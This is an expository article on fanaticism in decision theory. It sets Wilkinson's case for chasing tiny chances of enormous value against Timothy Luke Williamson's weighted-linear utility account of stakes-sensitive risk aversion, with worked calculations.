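# Timothy Luke Williamson on fanaticism: must we chase tiny chances of enormous value?

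## The case for fanaticism

In ethics and decision theory, fanaticism is the view that for any sure finite good and any probability above zero, some finite prize is large enough that having that chance of it is better than having the sure good. It is a view about how to rank prospects (also called lotteries), which are options described by their possible outcomes and the probability of each. A person who accepts fanaticism would give up a guaranteed benefit for a one-in-a-trillion chance of some greater benefit, and would do the same at one in a trillion trillion if the prize were made large enough.

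### Dyson's Wager and expected value

Many philosophers count it against a theory if it implies fanaticism. Hayden Wilkinson (2020) disagrees in *In defense of fanaticism*, which begins with a choice he calls Dyson's Wager. You have $2,000 to give away. One charity hands out bednets against malaria, and your gift will certainly prevent one death. The other funds speculative research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be ubiquitous in the far future and that the physicist Freeman Dyson first proposed for this purpose. If the universe has the right structure, which it probably does not, minds running on positronium could live blissful lives forever. There is a tiny probability that your donation, and only your donation, makes that happen.

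Expected value theory is the rule that ranks prospects by the sum of each outcome's value times its probability. Write v for the value of the sure good, V for the value of the prize and e for the probability of winning it. The sure good has an expected value of v. The long shot has an expected value of

e × V + (1 − e) × 0 = eV,

which is greater than v as soon as V is greater than v/e. Since e is above zero, v/e is a finite number, and some prize will always exceed it so long as value has no ceiling. Suppose the research has one chance in 10^100 of succeeding (10^100 is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe). Any prize above 10^100 lives then beats saving one life for certain.

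In Wilkinson's version of Dyson's Wager, the prize is infinitely many lives, but the definition of fanaticism requires only finite prizes, so nobody can avoid fanaticism by denying that infinite value is possible. Value has no upper limit here because of totalism, the view that an outcome's value is the sum of the value in all the lives it contains. Wilkinson assumes totalism throughout, though he thinks almost any plausible theory of value gives fanatical results when combined with expected value theory.

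A person can avoid those results by adopting expected utility theory, a more permissive rule that ranks prospects by probability-weighted utility. Utility may rise more slowly than value and may have an upper limit. If it has a limit, the long shot can lose however large V becomes. So Wilkinson needs more than the arithmetic above. He needs arguments that would persuade someone who has already given up expected value theory.

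### Pascal's mugging and the size of the future

Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, raises the same problem with finite numbers, which makes it harder to dismiss as far-fetched than the example of infinite lives on positronium. Eliezer Yudkowsky had coined the name two years earlier. In Bostrom's dialogue, a mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal to hand over 10 livres and promises to return ten times as much tomorrow. Pascal puts the chance of repayment at about one in 1,000. The mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times the money, and Pascal sensibly answers that he trusts the larger promise much less.

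That answer works only if Pascal's trust in the mugger falls as fast as the promised reward grows. The mugger avoids this by claiming magical powers that can produce any finite amount of happiness. Pascal admits to one chance in 10 quadrillion (10^16) that the man has such powers and will use them to keep any promise, however large. Pascal values his wallet at one happy day, so the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion (10^18) extra happy days. The expected gain is 100 days in exchange for one, and Pascal hands over the wallet. Bostrom's Pascal has already told the mugger that his utility has no upper bound and that he doesn't believe in risk aversion, but one could reject either commitment.

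Some serious arguments about the far future have the same structure. Bostrom (2012), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, estimates how many future lives would be lost if humanity died out or permanently ruined its prospects. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, it could support at least 10^16 lives of normal length. If future minds run mainly on computers, his lower bound rises to 10^52 lives. On the smaller figure, cutting the risk of catastrophe by a millionth of one percentage point is worth 100 million lives in expectation.

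The larger figure swamps everything else. Give it only a 1 percent chance of being right, and a cut in risk of a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point still comes to 10^50 × 10^−20 = 10^30 expected lives. (Bostrom prints a much lower result, equal to 10^20 lives. A reader who posted *help me understand this expected value calculation* on the Effective Altruism Forum could not make sense of it either. The slip does not affect his point.)

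This is why the problem matters to longtermists, who hold that improving the far future is among the most important things anyone can do. Bostrom calls estimates of a 10 to 20 percent risk of catastrophe this century fairly typical among those who have studied it, but one donor or research project is likely to make only a tiny difference to that risk. A longtermist who reasons by expected value will therefore repeatedly have to choose between a definite good now and a tiny increase in the chance of an astronomically good future. Balfour (2021) makes the resemblance to Pascal's mugging explicit in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, where a mugger in a pub wants a pint and argues from humanity's long-term prospects instead of from magic.

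Timothy Luke Williamson, an assistant professor of philosophy at Columbia University, thinks a rational person can decline such trades. He took his doctorate at the Australian National University and was then a research fellow at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. He is not the Oxford logician Timothy Williamson. In *On the Offense against Fanaticism*, Bottomley and Williamson (2024) reply to Wilkinson. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, they reject fanaticism and resist Wilkinson's core premises by "taking stakes-sensitive risk attitudes seriously", that is, by allowing that a person's willingness to take risks may change with how much there is to gain or lose.

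### The continuum argument

Wilkinson's own intuition runs against fanaticism, but he distrusts it because people handle small probabilities badly. In one experiment he cites, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as on evidence with a rate of 1 in 1,000,000. In another, many respondents thought an operation with a 1 percent chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. These findings may give his case only limited support, because they show people neglecting chances that are plainly big enough to matter. Someone could correct that mistake and still doubt that a chance of one in 10^100 should settle what to do.

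His positive arguments are better. The simplest, which he credits to Nick Beckstead, starts with a choice between saving one life for certain and a 0.999999 probability of saving 10^10 lives. Nearly everyone would prefer the second, since it adds a one-in-a-million chance of failure and multiplies the benefit by ten billion. Lowering the probability again by the same proportion, to 0.999999^2, and raising the prize to 10^(10^10) lives looks like another improvement. If each step improves on the one before, the process can continue until the probability of saving anyone is as small as you like. It falls below one in 10^100 after about 230 million steps.

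Each step relies on a principle called Minimal Trade-Offs. It holds that there is some number r below 1 such that, for any value v and any probability p, some multiplier r* makes the prospect of r* × v with probability r × p better than the prospect of v with probability p. In the example, r is 0.999999. The other premise is transitivity, which says that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. After n steps the probability is r^n, which falls below any e above zero if n is large enough. By transitivity, the last prospect is better than the sure good at the start, and raising its probability to e can only improve it. The argument therefore reaches fanaticism without calculating expected values.

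The order of the phrases in that principle matters because the same r has to work at every probability and for every prize. Suppose instead that the cut you would accept shrank at each step, from one part in a million to one part in four million, and so on. The probabilities could then stay above some threshold and never reach e, even though every trade was good.

Wilkinson regards this as the weakest of his four arguments. He concedes that a person may find it more plausible that Minimal Trade-Offs is false than that fanaticism is true, and that denying the principle causes no obvious problem except that it is counterintuitive. For example, the principle fails in expected utility theory if utility has an upper limit. Suppose the limit is 1 and the current prize has a utility of 0.9999999. If a trade cuts the probability of winning from 1 to 0.999999, expected utility is at most 0.999999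 however good the new prize is, so you should refuse. Refusing may seem a little timid, but a person could reasonably accept that rather than stake everything on one chance in 10^100.

### The Scale Independence dilemma

Wilkinson next argues that rejecting fanaticism has worse implications than it seems to. His argument relies on a principle he calls Scale Independence, which holds that if one prospect is at least as good as another, it remains so when you multiply every payoff in both by the same positive number. Suppose you must choose between one unit of value for sure and a 0.9 probability of two units. Wilkinson has no view about which is better, but he thinks the answer should be the same for a choice between two units for sure and a 0.9 probability of four, because the probabilities and the ratio between the payoffs are the same.

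This would be a bad principle for money. Your first dollar may matter much more to you than your hundredth, so it can make sense to gamble with small sums and play safe with large ones. Wilkinson replies that the payoffs here are amounts of moral value itself. Under totalism, an extra life of a given quality adds exactly as much value to a world of ten billion people as to a world of ten.

Wilkinson also argues from the way totalism measures value. Totalism fixes the ratios between differences in value but supplies no natural zero or unit, much as temperature can be measured in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Outcomes with values 1 and 2 on one scale could equally have values k and 2k on another. If the ranking of two prospects changes when the numbers get bigger, Wilkinson argues, then it must depend on facts about the outcomes that the theory of value leaves out. He calls this "double-dipping" and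 finds it absurd. But he seems to conflate writing k in place of 1, which changes nothing in the world, with multiplying the number of lives at stake by a thousand, which changes a great deal. A person can respond to the second change without believing in a natural unit of value.

If fanaticism is false, then there is some probability, say one in a million, and some sure good, say saving 1,000 lives, such that no prize at that probability is better than the sure good. You might still give up saving one life for certain to get a one-in-a-million chance of saving 10 billion. If the numbers of lives are multiplied by 1,000, the choice is between saving 1,000 lives for certain and a one-in-a-million chance of saving 10 trillion. You would have to refuse this gamble, because no prize is large enough at those odds. The odds and proportions are the same in both choices, but you have ranked the options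 in opposite ways, which violates Scale Independence. Anyone whose appetite for risk depends on the stakes will eventually violate it too.

To keep Scale Independence, the non-fanatic must hold that a one-in-a-million chance of any prize at all is no better than any certain good, however trivial. Wilkinson argues that this has a worse consequence, which arises in any sequence of probabilities from one in a million to 1, however finely spaced. If a large enough prize could always make up for moving down to the next probability, the continuum argument would apply again and lead to fanaticism. So the sequence must contain two adjacent probabilities, as close together as we like, where no prize at the lower one is better than any positive prize at the higher one. An astronomical number of lives at the lower probability would be no better than a moment's mild pleasure for one person at the higher.

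Theories that tell people to ignore all probabilities below a fixed threshold, as the Comte de Buffon proposed in the eighteenth century, have this feature. Wilkinson also worries that, in practice, nobody knows the probability of anything precisely enough to say which side of the threshold it falls on.

One can reply that fanaticism is also very sensitive to small differences, since raising the probability of a huge prize from zero to one in 10^100 can reverse a decision. Wilkinson thinks the step from impossible to possible is a difference in kind, so it more plausibly makes a large difference. He puts little weight on this argument and grants that some readers will find both kinds of sensitivity troubling.

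The dilemma applies to the two most familiar ways of avoiding fanaticism, because bounded utility conflicts with Scale Independence and Buffon's rule is absurdly sensitive to tiny differences. How serious a problem this is depends on how bad it is to violate Scale Independence, and the argument that it is bad rests mainly on Wilkinson's sense that prospects of the same shape should be judged the same way. He also offers two arguments he considers even stronger, about a non-fanatic's uncertainty over events in ancient Egypt and the Indus Valley.

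### Timid, reckless or non-transitive

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) uses the same chain of trades for a different purpose. You are on your deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then keeps offering trades that each multiply the years by ten and cut the probability by 0.1%. You accept 50,000 trades and die that night, holding a ticket that had less than one chance in 10^21 of giving you 10^50,000 years.

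From this they derive a trilemma. Every theory of the value of prospects must be timid, reckless or non-transitive:

- A timid theory permits passing up an arbitrarily large increase in a payoff to prevent a tiny fall in its probability. However strictly one defines "tiny", there will be some payoff and some pair of close probabilities for which no finite increase is enough.
- A reckless theory ranks an arbitrarily small chance of some finite payoff above any sure thing. Beckstead and Thomas note that this is nearly the same as what Wilkinson calls fanaticism.
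- A non-transitive theory allows A to be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

The proof assumes that a theory is not timid, so a large enough prize can always make up for a slight cut in probability. A finite number of slight cuts will bring the probability from 1 down to any level above zero, so by transitivity the theory is reckless. The definition of timidity also deals with the worry that the cuts might shrink towards a threshold without ever passing it, because once the probability is close to the threshold, one slight cut reaches it and another goes past it.

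Beckstead and Thomas give a further argument against timidity, in which the individual trades are harder to refuse. Imagine a raffle with a 0.1 probability of saving 1,000 lives. It is redesigned so that a win usually saves 10,000, but one win in a hundred saves only 999. That is surely better. A second redesign raises the usual number to 100,000 and lowers the bad one to 998. After 1,000 rounds, a win usually saves 10^1003 people and in the bad case saves nobody. Together, the redesigns have enormously increased the prize while lowering its probability from 0.1 to 0.099, and timid theories sometimes imply that such a trade should be rejected. But rejecting it means that, at some round, a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving one more life must rank above a tenfold increase in lives saved that is 99 times as likely. This seems to answer the earlier reply, that refusing a trade is only slightly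 odd, more directly than the continuum argument does.

Recklessness also has strange consequences. A reckless person can build a gamble like the St Petersburg game, an old puzzle about a bet with infinite expected value. She starts with any payoff, then picks a second so large that a 1/2 chance of it is better than the first for sure, then a third so large that a 1/4 chance of it is better than the second for sure, and so on. A gamble that offers all these prizes at these odds is better than every one of its own possible results. If you hold one such gamble and a friend holds an independent copy, you would rather have your gamble than whatever finite prize your friend's pays, even though the two gambles are equally good.

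Given very weak further assumptions, recklessness also leads to ranking any chance of an infinite payoff above every finite good. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who could build a utopia but instead spend nearly everything on research into infinite value. They continue even as they grow more certain that the research will fail, because they are never certain enough to stop.

Beckstead and Thomas conclude that all three options are "deeply unpalatable" and leave the matter as a paradox. Wilkinson considers much the same options but accepts fanaticism, because he thinks rejecting it has worse implications. He also finds expected value theory more plausible because it implies fanaticism. The disagreement is partly about which implications to weigh. Wilkinson's article mostly describes what non-fanatics must accept, and it hardly discusses the St Petersburg gambles that trouble Beckstead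 and Thomas.

Giving up transitivity would avoid both timidity and recklessness. Beckstead and Thomas are not inclined to do so, though they grant that their arguments could reasonably make someone more confident in that option. It would be awkward for Williamson, who argues against intransitive preferences in another article, *A risky challenge for intransitive preferences* (abstract on PhilPeople). He argues that anyone who thinks such preferences can be rational must either deny State-wise Dominance, roughly the principle that an option which does better however things turn out is the better option, or accept that rationality can require a person to spend money on swapping the labels on a fair lottery's tickets. A non-fanatic who keeps transitivity must at some point in the devil's sequence be timid and turn down a trade that multiplies the prize and barely changes the odds, and he needs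 a better reason for refusing than disliking where the sequence ends.

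## Williamson's theory of rational risk aversion

Williamson's reason for refusing comes from a general theory of risk he developed with Christopher Bottomley, a philosopher at Princeton University. In *Rational risk‐aversion* (2024), they argue that expected utility theory forbids many reasonable preferences, and that the best-known alternative, by the philosopher Lara Buchak, has a different flaw. They would replace both with weighted-linear utility, a rule from economics, and offer a new account of why a rational person might follow it. The first chapter of Williamson's 2021 doctoral thesis, most of it joint work with Bottomley, covers the same material.

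### The Allais choices

In 1953, the French economist Maurice Allais published the classic problem for expected utility theory, which consists of two choices. In the first, you can have a 10 percent chance of $5 million or an 11 percent chance of $1 million. In the second, you can have $1 million for certain, or a gamble with an 89 percent chance of $1 million, a 10 percent chance of $5 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), most people choose the chance of $5 million in the first and the certain $1 million in the second.

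No assignment of utilities produces both answers. The first preference means that

0.10 u($5m) + 0.90 u($0) > 0.11 u($1m) + 0.89 u($0).

Subtract 0.89 u($0) from each side and you get

0.10 u($5m) + 0.01 u($0) > 0.11 u($1m).

The second preference means u($1m) is greater than 0.89 u($1m) + 0.10 u($5m) + 0.01 u($0). Subtracting 0.89 u($1m) from each side gives 0.11 u($1m) > 0.10 u($5m) + 0.01 u($0), which is the reverse of the inequality from the first preference.

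These people violate a principle called Independence. Under Independence, if you prefer one prospect to another, you should still prefer it after mixing each, in the same proportion, with any third prospect. The two Allais choices differ only in what happens the other 89 percent of the time, when you get nothing in the first and $1 million in the second. By Independence, this difference shouldn't affect your preference. Most people seem to think it matters, because it makes a guarantee possible in the second choice.

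Defenders of expected utility theory often reply that the outcomes are misdescribed. Getting nothing after turning down a certain million is worse than simply getting nothing, because you will regret your choice. If regret is part of the outcome, the contradiction disappears. But if we may redescribe outcomes whenever preferences clash, we can make almost any preferences fit the theory, and it then rules out very little.

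The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates a more general complaint about expected utility theory with two coffee drinkers, who both prefer one cup for certain to a coin toss between none and two. The first can't tolerate more than one cup. The second enjoys each of her first several cups equally, but would give up a guaranteed minimum only for a very good upside. Expected utility theory can represent their shared preference only with a utility curve that flattens as the cups add up. This is right for the first drinker but seems wrong for the second, who values another cup just as much and simply dislikes the gamble.

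### Buchak's theory

Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility, from her 2013 book *Risk and Rationality*, adds a risk function r to the usual utilities and probabilities. It takes each probability between 0 and 1 to a weight between 0 and 1, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. To evaluate a prospect, put its outcomes in order from worst to best. Start with the utility of the worst, which you are sure to get at least. Then add each step up to the next outcome, multiplied by r of the probability of doing at least that well:

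u₁ + r(p₂ + … + pₙ)(u₂ − u₁) + r(p₃ + … + pₙ)(u₃ − u₂) + … + r(pₙ)(uₙ − uₙ₋₁).

If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², a benefit with a 50 percent chance counts for a quarter of its size, and one with a 10 percent chance counts for a hundredth. The second coffee drinker can now have a straight utility curve and a cautious risk function.

John Quiggin proposed the same formula in 1982 to describe how people in fact behave, as Easwaran (2026) points out in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*. Buchak's contribution was to defend it as a standard of rationality. On her view, reasoning well about means and ends requires that improving any possible outcome makes a prospect better, but the improvement need not count in proportion to the outcome's probability. People may decide for themselves how much to care about the better and worse possibilities.

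The theory easily accommodates most people's preferences in the Allais choices, at least as those choices stand. If utility is the square root of the amount of money and r(p) = p², the 10 percent chance of $5 million scores about 22.4 and the 11 percent chance of $1 million scores 12.1. In the second choice, the certain million scores 1,000 and the alternative scores about 992.5.

In *No escape from Allais*, Thoma and Weisberg (2019) think this success is an illusion. They argue that Buchak's theory applies only in the "grand world" setting, where outcomes include everything a person cares about, and that it struggles with the usual Allais preferences there. It may struggle because someone who receives a certain million still faces illness, luck in love and other uncertainties, so the "sure thing" is itself a gamble over many possible lives. Buchak's theory explains the appeal of a guarantee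 by the weight it puts on the worst outcomes, and that explanation is weaker when nothing is guaranteed.

### Betweenness

Williamson and Bottomley have a different objection, which applies even if Buchak gets the Allais choices right. It concerns Betweenness, the principle that if you are indifferent between two prospects, you are also indifferent between either of them and a random draw between them. Betweenness follows from Independence but is much weaker, because it only covers mixing two equally good prospects with each other. It allows your preference between two prospects to change when each is mixed with a third, as most people's preferences do in the Allais choices.

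The thesis shows how Buchak's theory violates it. Keep the square-root utility and r(p) = p², and consider a coin toss between $1 and $25. Its score is 1 + 0.25 × (5 − 1) = 2, which is also the score of $4 for certain, so you are indifferent between them. Now suppose another coin decides whether you get the $4 or the first coin toss. You have a one-quarter chance of $1, a one-half chance of $4 and a one-quarter chance of $25. The score is

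1 + 0.75² × (2 − 1) + 0.25² × (5 − 2) = 1.75.

A coin toss between two things you value at $4 each is worth a little over $3.06 to you, so you would rather have $3.07 than the toss.

This happens because the weights don't change in proportion to the probabilities. In the original coin toss, the $25 prize has a weight of 0.25. The second coin halves the prize's probability but cuts its weight by three quarters, to 0.0625. The weight on the $1 outcome falls by less than half, from 0.75 to 0.4375. The mixture therefore loses more value at the top than it gains at the bottom. Any cautious person with a convex risk function, one that gets steeper as the probability rises, will be averse to at least some random draws of this kind and at best indifferent to the rest.

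To show that this is irrational and not just odd, the thesis uses a case called Three Boxes, which can be put with the same prospects. The first box contains $4. The second contains a ticket for the coin toss between $1 and $25. The third contains one or the other, already decided by a fair coin. If you opened the third box, you would find either $4 or a ticket that you value at exactly $4, so why would you pay 90 cents to avoid it?

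A defender of Buchak can reply that outcomes may interact. A prospect as a whole could have features that neither of its ingredients has, such as how spread out its results are, and you might reasonably care about them. Something like this looks right in some cases. Suppose an indivisible good must go to one of two people with equal claims. You may be indifferent about who gets it and still prefer to toss a coin, because that is fairer.

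But in that case the coin toss adds a fair procedure, which a supporter of Betweenness can count as part of the outcome. The draw between the boxes adds nothing similar. The third box even has a smaller chance of leaving you with only $1 than the second (one in four instead of one in two), so a special concern for the worst result doesn't obviously explain why it should be worse. The argument isn't a proof, since Buchak could insist that the whole distribution matters and the contents of the boxes don't. Still, she would need to explain what is bad about the draw. Williamson and Bottomley think philosophers had overlooked Betweenness, and the Three Boxes case suggests that this was a serious omission.

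### Weighted-linear utility

The task is then to find a rule that permits the Allais choices and respects Betweenness. Economists already had one. *Explicit representation of disappointment aversion* (2020), an article in the journal *Theoretical Economics*, credits it to work by Chew Soo Hong and Kenneth MacCrimmon from 1979. Each outcome x has a utility u(x), as before, and also a positive weight w(x) that depends on what the outcome is. The value of a prospect is the average of weight times utility, divided by the average weight:

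V = [p₁w(x₁)u(x₁) + … + pₙw(xₙ)u(xₙ)] / [p₁w(x₁) + … + pₙw(xₙ)].

A student's overall grade works similarly if the final exam counts three times as much as a quiz. When every outcome has the same weight, the weights cancel and the rule is expected utility theory. They also cancel when there is only one possible outcome, so they don't affect how good an outcome is when you are sure to get it.

The rule satisfies Betweenness. If two prospects both have value v, then the top of each one's fraction is v times the bottom. Mixing the prospects averages the tops and the bottoms, so the new top is still v times the new bottom, and the mixture also has value v.

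The rule violates Independence, however, because two prospects of equal value can have different average weights. When you mix each of them with a third prospect, the one with more weight has a greater effect on the mixture's value.

The thesis gives an example in which utility is again √x and the weight of x dollars is 1/(1 + x^(1/4)), so that smaller sums have greater weight. Take a coin toss between $0 and $100. The weight of $0 is 1, and the weight of $100 is about 0.24. The value is

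(0.5 × 1 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.24 × 10) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.24) ≈ 1.94,

and squaring this gives $3.75. Expected utility theory with the same utilities puts it at $25. For a coin toss between $10,000 and $20,000 the two theories nearly agree, at about $14,180 and $14,570, because the weights of those outcomes (0.091 and 0.078) are close together.

The same functions also produce the Allais choices. The table below gives the guaranteed sum of money that is as good as each gamble according to each theory. All the calculations use √x as the utility function. Those for Buchak's theory use the risk function r(p) = p², and those for weighted-linear utility use the thesis's weights.

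| Prospect | Expected utility | Risk-weighted | Weighted-linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of $5m | $50,000 | $500 | $26 |
| 11% chance of $1m | $12,100 | $146 | $14 |
| 89% chance of $1m, 10% of $5m, 1% of nothing | $1,240,000 | $985,000 | $658,000 |
| $1m for certain | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

In the third prospect, the 1 percent chance of nothing gets about a quarter of the total weight, enough to make the certain million better. These weights are far too cautious to match anyone's real attitude, since hardly anybody would sell a one-in-ten chance of $5 million for $26. They illustrate how the rule works, and milder weights would give less extreme prices.

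The weights cannot fall too quickly as outcomes improve, though, because a better prize could then make a prospect worse. With a weight of 1/(1 + x), for example, a coin toss between $0 and $1 would be worth 11 cents, and raising the prize to $100 would lower its value to about one cent. The thesis's weights fall slowly enough to avoid this.

In the thesis, weights measure the significance of outcomes, not how likely a person thinks they are. In the coin toss between $0 and $100, the worse outcome has about 81 percent of the total weight, but in the one between $10,000 and $20,000, the worse outcome has only 54 percent. Both tosses could use the same coin, so no belief about the coin explains both numbers. The person knows that the coin is fair and thinks that ending up with nothing is a more significant possibility than winning $100, so it should count for more when she evaluates any prospect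 in which it might happen.

This differs from Buchak's theory, where an outcome has no fixed importance. How much $4 counts there depends on how likely you are to get something better, and $4 may be the best outcome of one prospect and the worst of another. Attaching weights to the outcomes themselves seems the more natural way to describe someone who especially wants to avoid destitution or death. It may also help with Thoma and Weisberg's objection. A gamble inside a larger gamble contributes through its own value and its own average weight, however its outcomes rank against the others. Williamson's theory can therefore still accommodate the Allais choices in the grand world if the lives you might lead after winning nothing have, on average, enough extra weight.

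One could object that "significance" is just another name for how good or bad an outcome is, which utility was already meant to capture. The reply must be that utility determines how you rank outcomes that are certain, while weight affects your choices only when the outcome is uncertain. This makes the distinction coherent, but it doesn't explain why significance should vary in the way a cautious person thinks it does.

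A more familiar worry, which the Stanford Encyclopedia lists as the most widely discussed, is that people who follow any theory that gives up Independence may fail to carry out their own plans. Suppose someone with the thesis's weights has an 11 percent chance of reaching a second stage, where she can take $1 million or gamble on a 10/11 chance of $5 million. Beforehand, she would plan to gamble, because she prefers a 10 percent chance of $5 million to an 11 percent chance of $1 million. But if she reaches the second stage, she will take the million. She might even pay in advance to commit herself to gambling. Betweenness rules out paying to avoid the third box, but it doesn't prevent this problem.

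### Why the stakes might matter

Williamson and Bottomley also complain that expected utility theory and Buchak's theory both hold a person to one attitude to risk, however much she is betting. Both theories do let her be more careful with large sums if each extra dollar is worth less to her than the last.

But a utility curve can't explain every sensible aversion to risk. The economist Matthew Rabin proved in 2000 that someone who follows expected utility theory, and who would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 at any level of wealth, must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any amount, however large. That is absurd, even though turning down the small bet is sensible. Roughly, turning down the small bet at every level of wealth means that the value of an extra dollar falls by at least an eleventh for every $210 you gain. When the value falls that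 fast, even unlimited gains have a finite total value, which in this case is too small to make up for losing $1,000.

Buchak's theory can avoid this. Imagine someone who values every extra dollar equally and whose risk function gives r(0.5) = 0.45. He takes an even bet only when the gain is more than about 1.22 times the loss, so he refuses an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 but accepts an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining $1,223.

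But he must use the same ratio for all stakes. He needs more than $1.22 to risk a dollar and more than $1.22 million to risk a million. Suppose he thinks $1.10 is enough in the first case but wants $5 million in the second. Buchak's theory allows this only if the dollars are not equally valuable to him, and we have supposed that they are. In her theory, as in expected utility theory, multiplying all the utilities in a prospect by a positive number multiplies its score by the same number, so scaling every prospect this way never changes their ranking. In *On Risk and Rationality*, Brad Armendt, a philosopher at Arizona State University, discusses whether one risk function should apply globally. Williamson's thesis draws on Armendt's complaint that Buchak's theory fixes a single attitude to risk for all stakes.

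Weighted-linear utility gives the miser what he wants. Let his present position have a utility of zero. He should accept an even chance of gaining G or losing L if

w(G) × G > w(−L) × L.

The ratio he demands therefore depends on the weights of the two outcomes, which can be almost equal when a dollar is at stake and very different when a million is. He can value every dollar equally and still have what Williamson calls a stakes-sensitive attitude to risk.

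Betweenness alone does not make Williamson's theory sensitive to stakes. The theory of disappointment aversion, which *Explicit representation of disappointment aversion* also discusses, satisfies Betweenness too. It gives extra weight to outcomes that are no better than the value of the prospect as a whole. Yet if you multiply all the utilities by ten, the same outcomes are disappointing and the ranking does not change. So the case for weights that depend on the outcomes themselves has to rest on stakes-sensitivity being reasonable in its own right.

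How convincing this is depends on whether we can measure the value of some things without looking at how people gamble. It is hard to tell with money, because someone who becomes cautious when millions are at stake probably does care less about his second million than his first, and a flattening utility curve may be enough to describe him. The case is stronger where we have an independent reason to think that value adds up evenly, as totalists think it does for lives. A person could agree that each life saved is as valuable as any other and still want much better odds before risking a thousand lives than before risking one.

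The theory allows her to be more cautious when the stakes are high, but doesn't require it. Her weights could be constant, in which case she follows expected utility theory, or they could make her bolder. With the thesis's weights, her caution depends on how much more significant she finds the worst outcome than the best, not on the size of the sums alone. That gap is widest when she might win a fortune or get nothing. A coin toss between nothing and $10,000 is worth only $69 to her, against $2,500 under expected utility theory, while one between $10,000 and $20,000 is worth almost the same as under expected utility theory.

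## How Williamson answers Wilkinson

*On the Offense against Fanaticism* applies this idea about stakes to tiny chances of enormous value. Bottomley and Williamson describe fanatics as claiming that we "must give up guaranteed goods in pursuit of extremely improbable Utopia". They take Wilkinson to argue that anyone who refuses has to violate at least one plausible requirement of rationality. They reply that stakes-sensitivity lets us resist his core premises.

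The abstract on PhilPeople doesn't name those premises, but Minimal Trade-Offs and Scale Independence are the obvious candidates, and weighted-linear utility is the natural way to resist them. The calculations below show how such an answer could work, but they don't come from the article.

### Which kinds of caution avoid fanaticism

Being cautious about risk is not enough to avoid fanaticism. Suppose a prospect saves V lives with probability p and otherwise saves nobody, and let utility be the number of lives saved, so that it has no upper limit. Buchak's theory values this prospect at r(p)V. For any fixed p with r(p) above zero, a large enough V makes this value greater than that of any given sure good. Someone with r(p) = p² treats one chance in 10^100 as if it were one in 10^200. She needs a much bigger prize than someone who maximizes expected value, but a large enough prize will still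 persuade her. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, also thinks that Buchak's theory has serious difficulty with fanaticism about finite prizes.

The one exception Wilkinson notes is a risk function that treats some probabilities above zero as zero. Suppose r(p) = 0 for every probability up to one in a million. A one-in-a-million chance of saving ten billion people then scores the same as no chance of saving anyone. This is Buffon's threshold again, with the same extreme sensitivity to tiny differences in probability. It also violates Stochastic Dominance, which Wilkinson assumes throughout. Part of that principle is that improving one of a prospect's possible outcomes, without changing the probabilities, improves the prospect.

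Weighted-linear utility has a better way out, because its weights depend on the size of the prize. Set the weight of saving nobody at 1, and let the weights fall as outcomes improve. The prospect is then worth

p × w(V) × V / [p × w(V) + (1 − p)].

Everything turns on whether w(V) × V, the prize's weight times its utility, has a ceiling. If it can never exceed some number c, then the top of the fraction is at most pc. The bottom is always more than 1 − p, so no prize at probability p is worth more than

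pc/(1 − p).

This limit shrinks towards zero as p does, so when p is low enough, even a modest sure good is better than a chance p of any prize. If there is no ceiling, the top can grow as large as you like while the bottom never exceeds 1, so the person is a fanatic.

The weights in Williamson's thesis impose no ceiling of this kind. For utility u, the weight is 1/(1 + √u), so weight times utility grows without limit, roughly like √u. Someone with those weights is extremely cautious but still a fanatic. The table shows how large a prize must be under each rule for a one in 10^100 chance of winning it to beat saving one life for certain.

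| Rule | Prize needed |
|---|---|
| Expected value theory | about 10^100 lives |
| Buchak's theory with r(p) = p² | about 10^200 lives |
| Weighted-linear utility with the thesis's weights | about 10^200 lives |
| Weighted-linear utility with a ceiling of one million | no prize is enough |

So Williamson's theory allows a person to avoid fanaticism, but it doesn't guarantee that a cautious person will.

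### An example in lives saved

One set of weights that does have a ceiling is

w(v) = K(1 − e^(−v/K))/v,

where v is the number of lives saved, K is one million, e is about 2.718 and w(0) is 1. Multiplying the weight by v gives K(1 − e^(−v/K)), which keeps rising as v rises but never reaches K. The ceiling c is therefore one million. So long as no outcome is worse than saving nobody, these weights also respect Stochastic Dominance, because improving an outcome raises the top of the fraction and lowers the bottom.

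At ordinary stakes, someone with these weights behaves almost exactly like an expected value maximiser. She values a coin toss between saving nobody and saving 100 people at only about a thousandth of a life less than saving 50 people for certain. Her caution becomes noticeable only when the numbers get very large, where many people think expected value theory goes wrong. Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, compares otherwise plausible approaches to decision theory with a physics theory that falters for extremely small masses or extremely high speeds.

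Now offer her a choice between saving 10 people for certain and a one-in-1,000 chance of saving a million. The prize has a weight of about 0.632, so the chance is worth

0.001 × 0.632 × 1,000,000 / (0.001 × 0.632 + 0.999) ≈ 632 lives,

and she takes it. Multiply both payoffs by 1,000. She can save 10,000 people for certain or have a one-in-1,000 chance of saving a billion. The chance has an expected value of a million lives, but it is worth only about 1,001 to her, so she saves the 10,000. Raising the prize further would make no difference, because pc/(1 − p) is also about 1,001. She has reversed her ranking when only the scale changed, which violates Scale Independence.

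The same formula gives the longest odds she would ever accept. She will give up the certainty of saving v people only if the chance of the prize is greater than v/(v + K). That is about one in a million when one life is at stake, one in a thousand for a thousand lives, and one in two for a million. In Barrett's Long-Shot Utopia, you can either save a thousand lives through a malaria charity or fund research on a mythical substance that might bring about a long and glorious future. She would save the thousand if the research had less than about one chance in a thousand of working.

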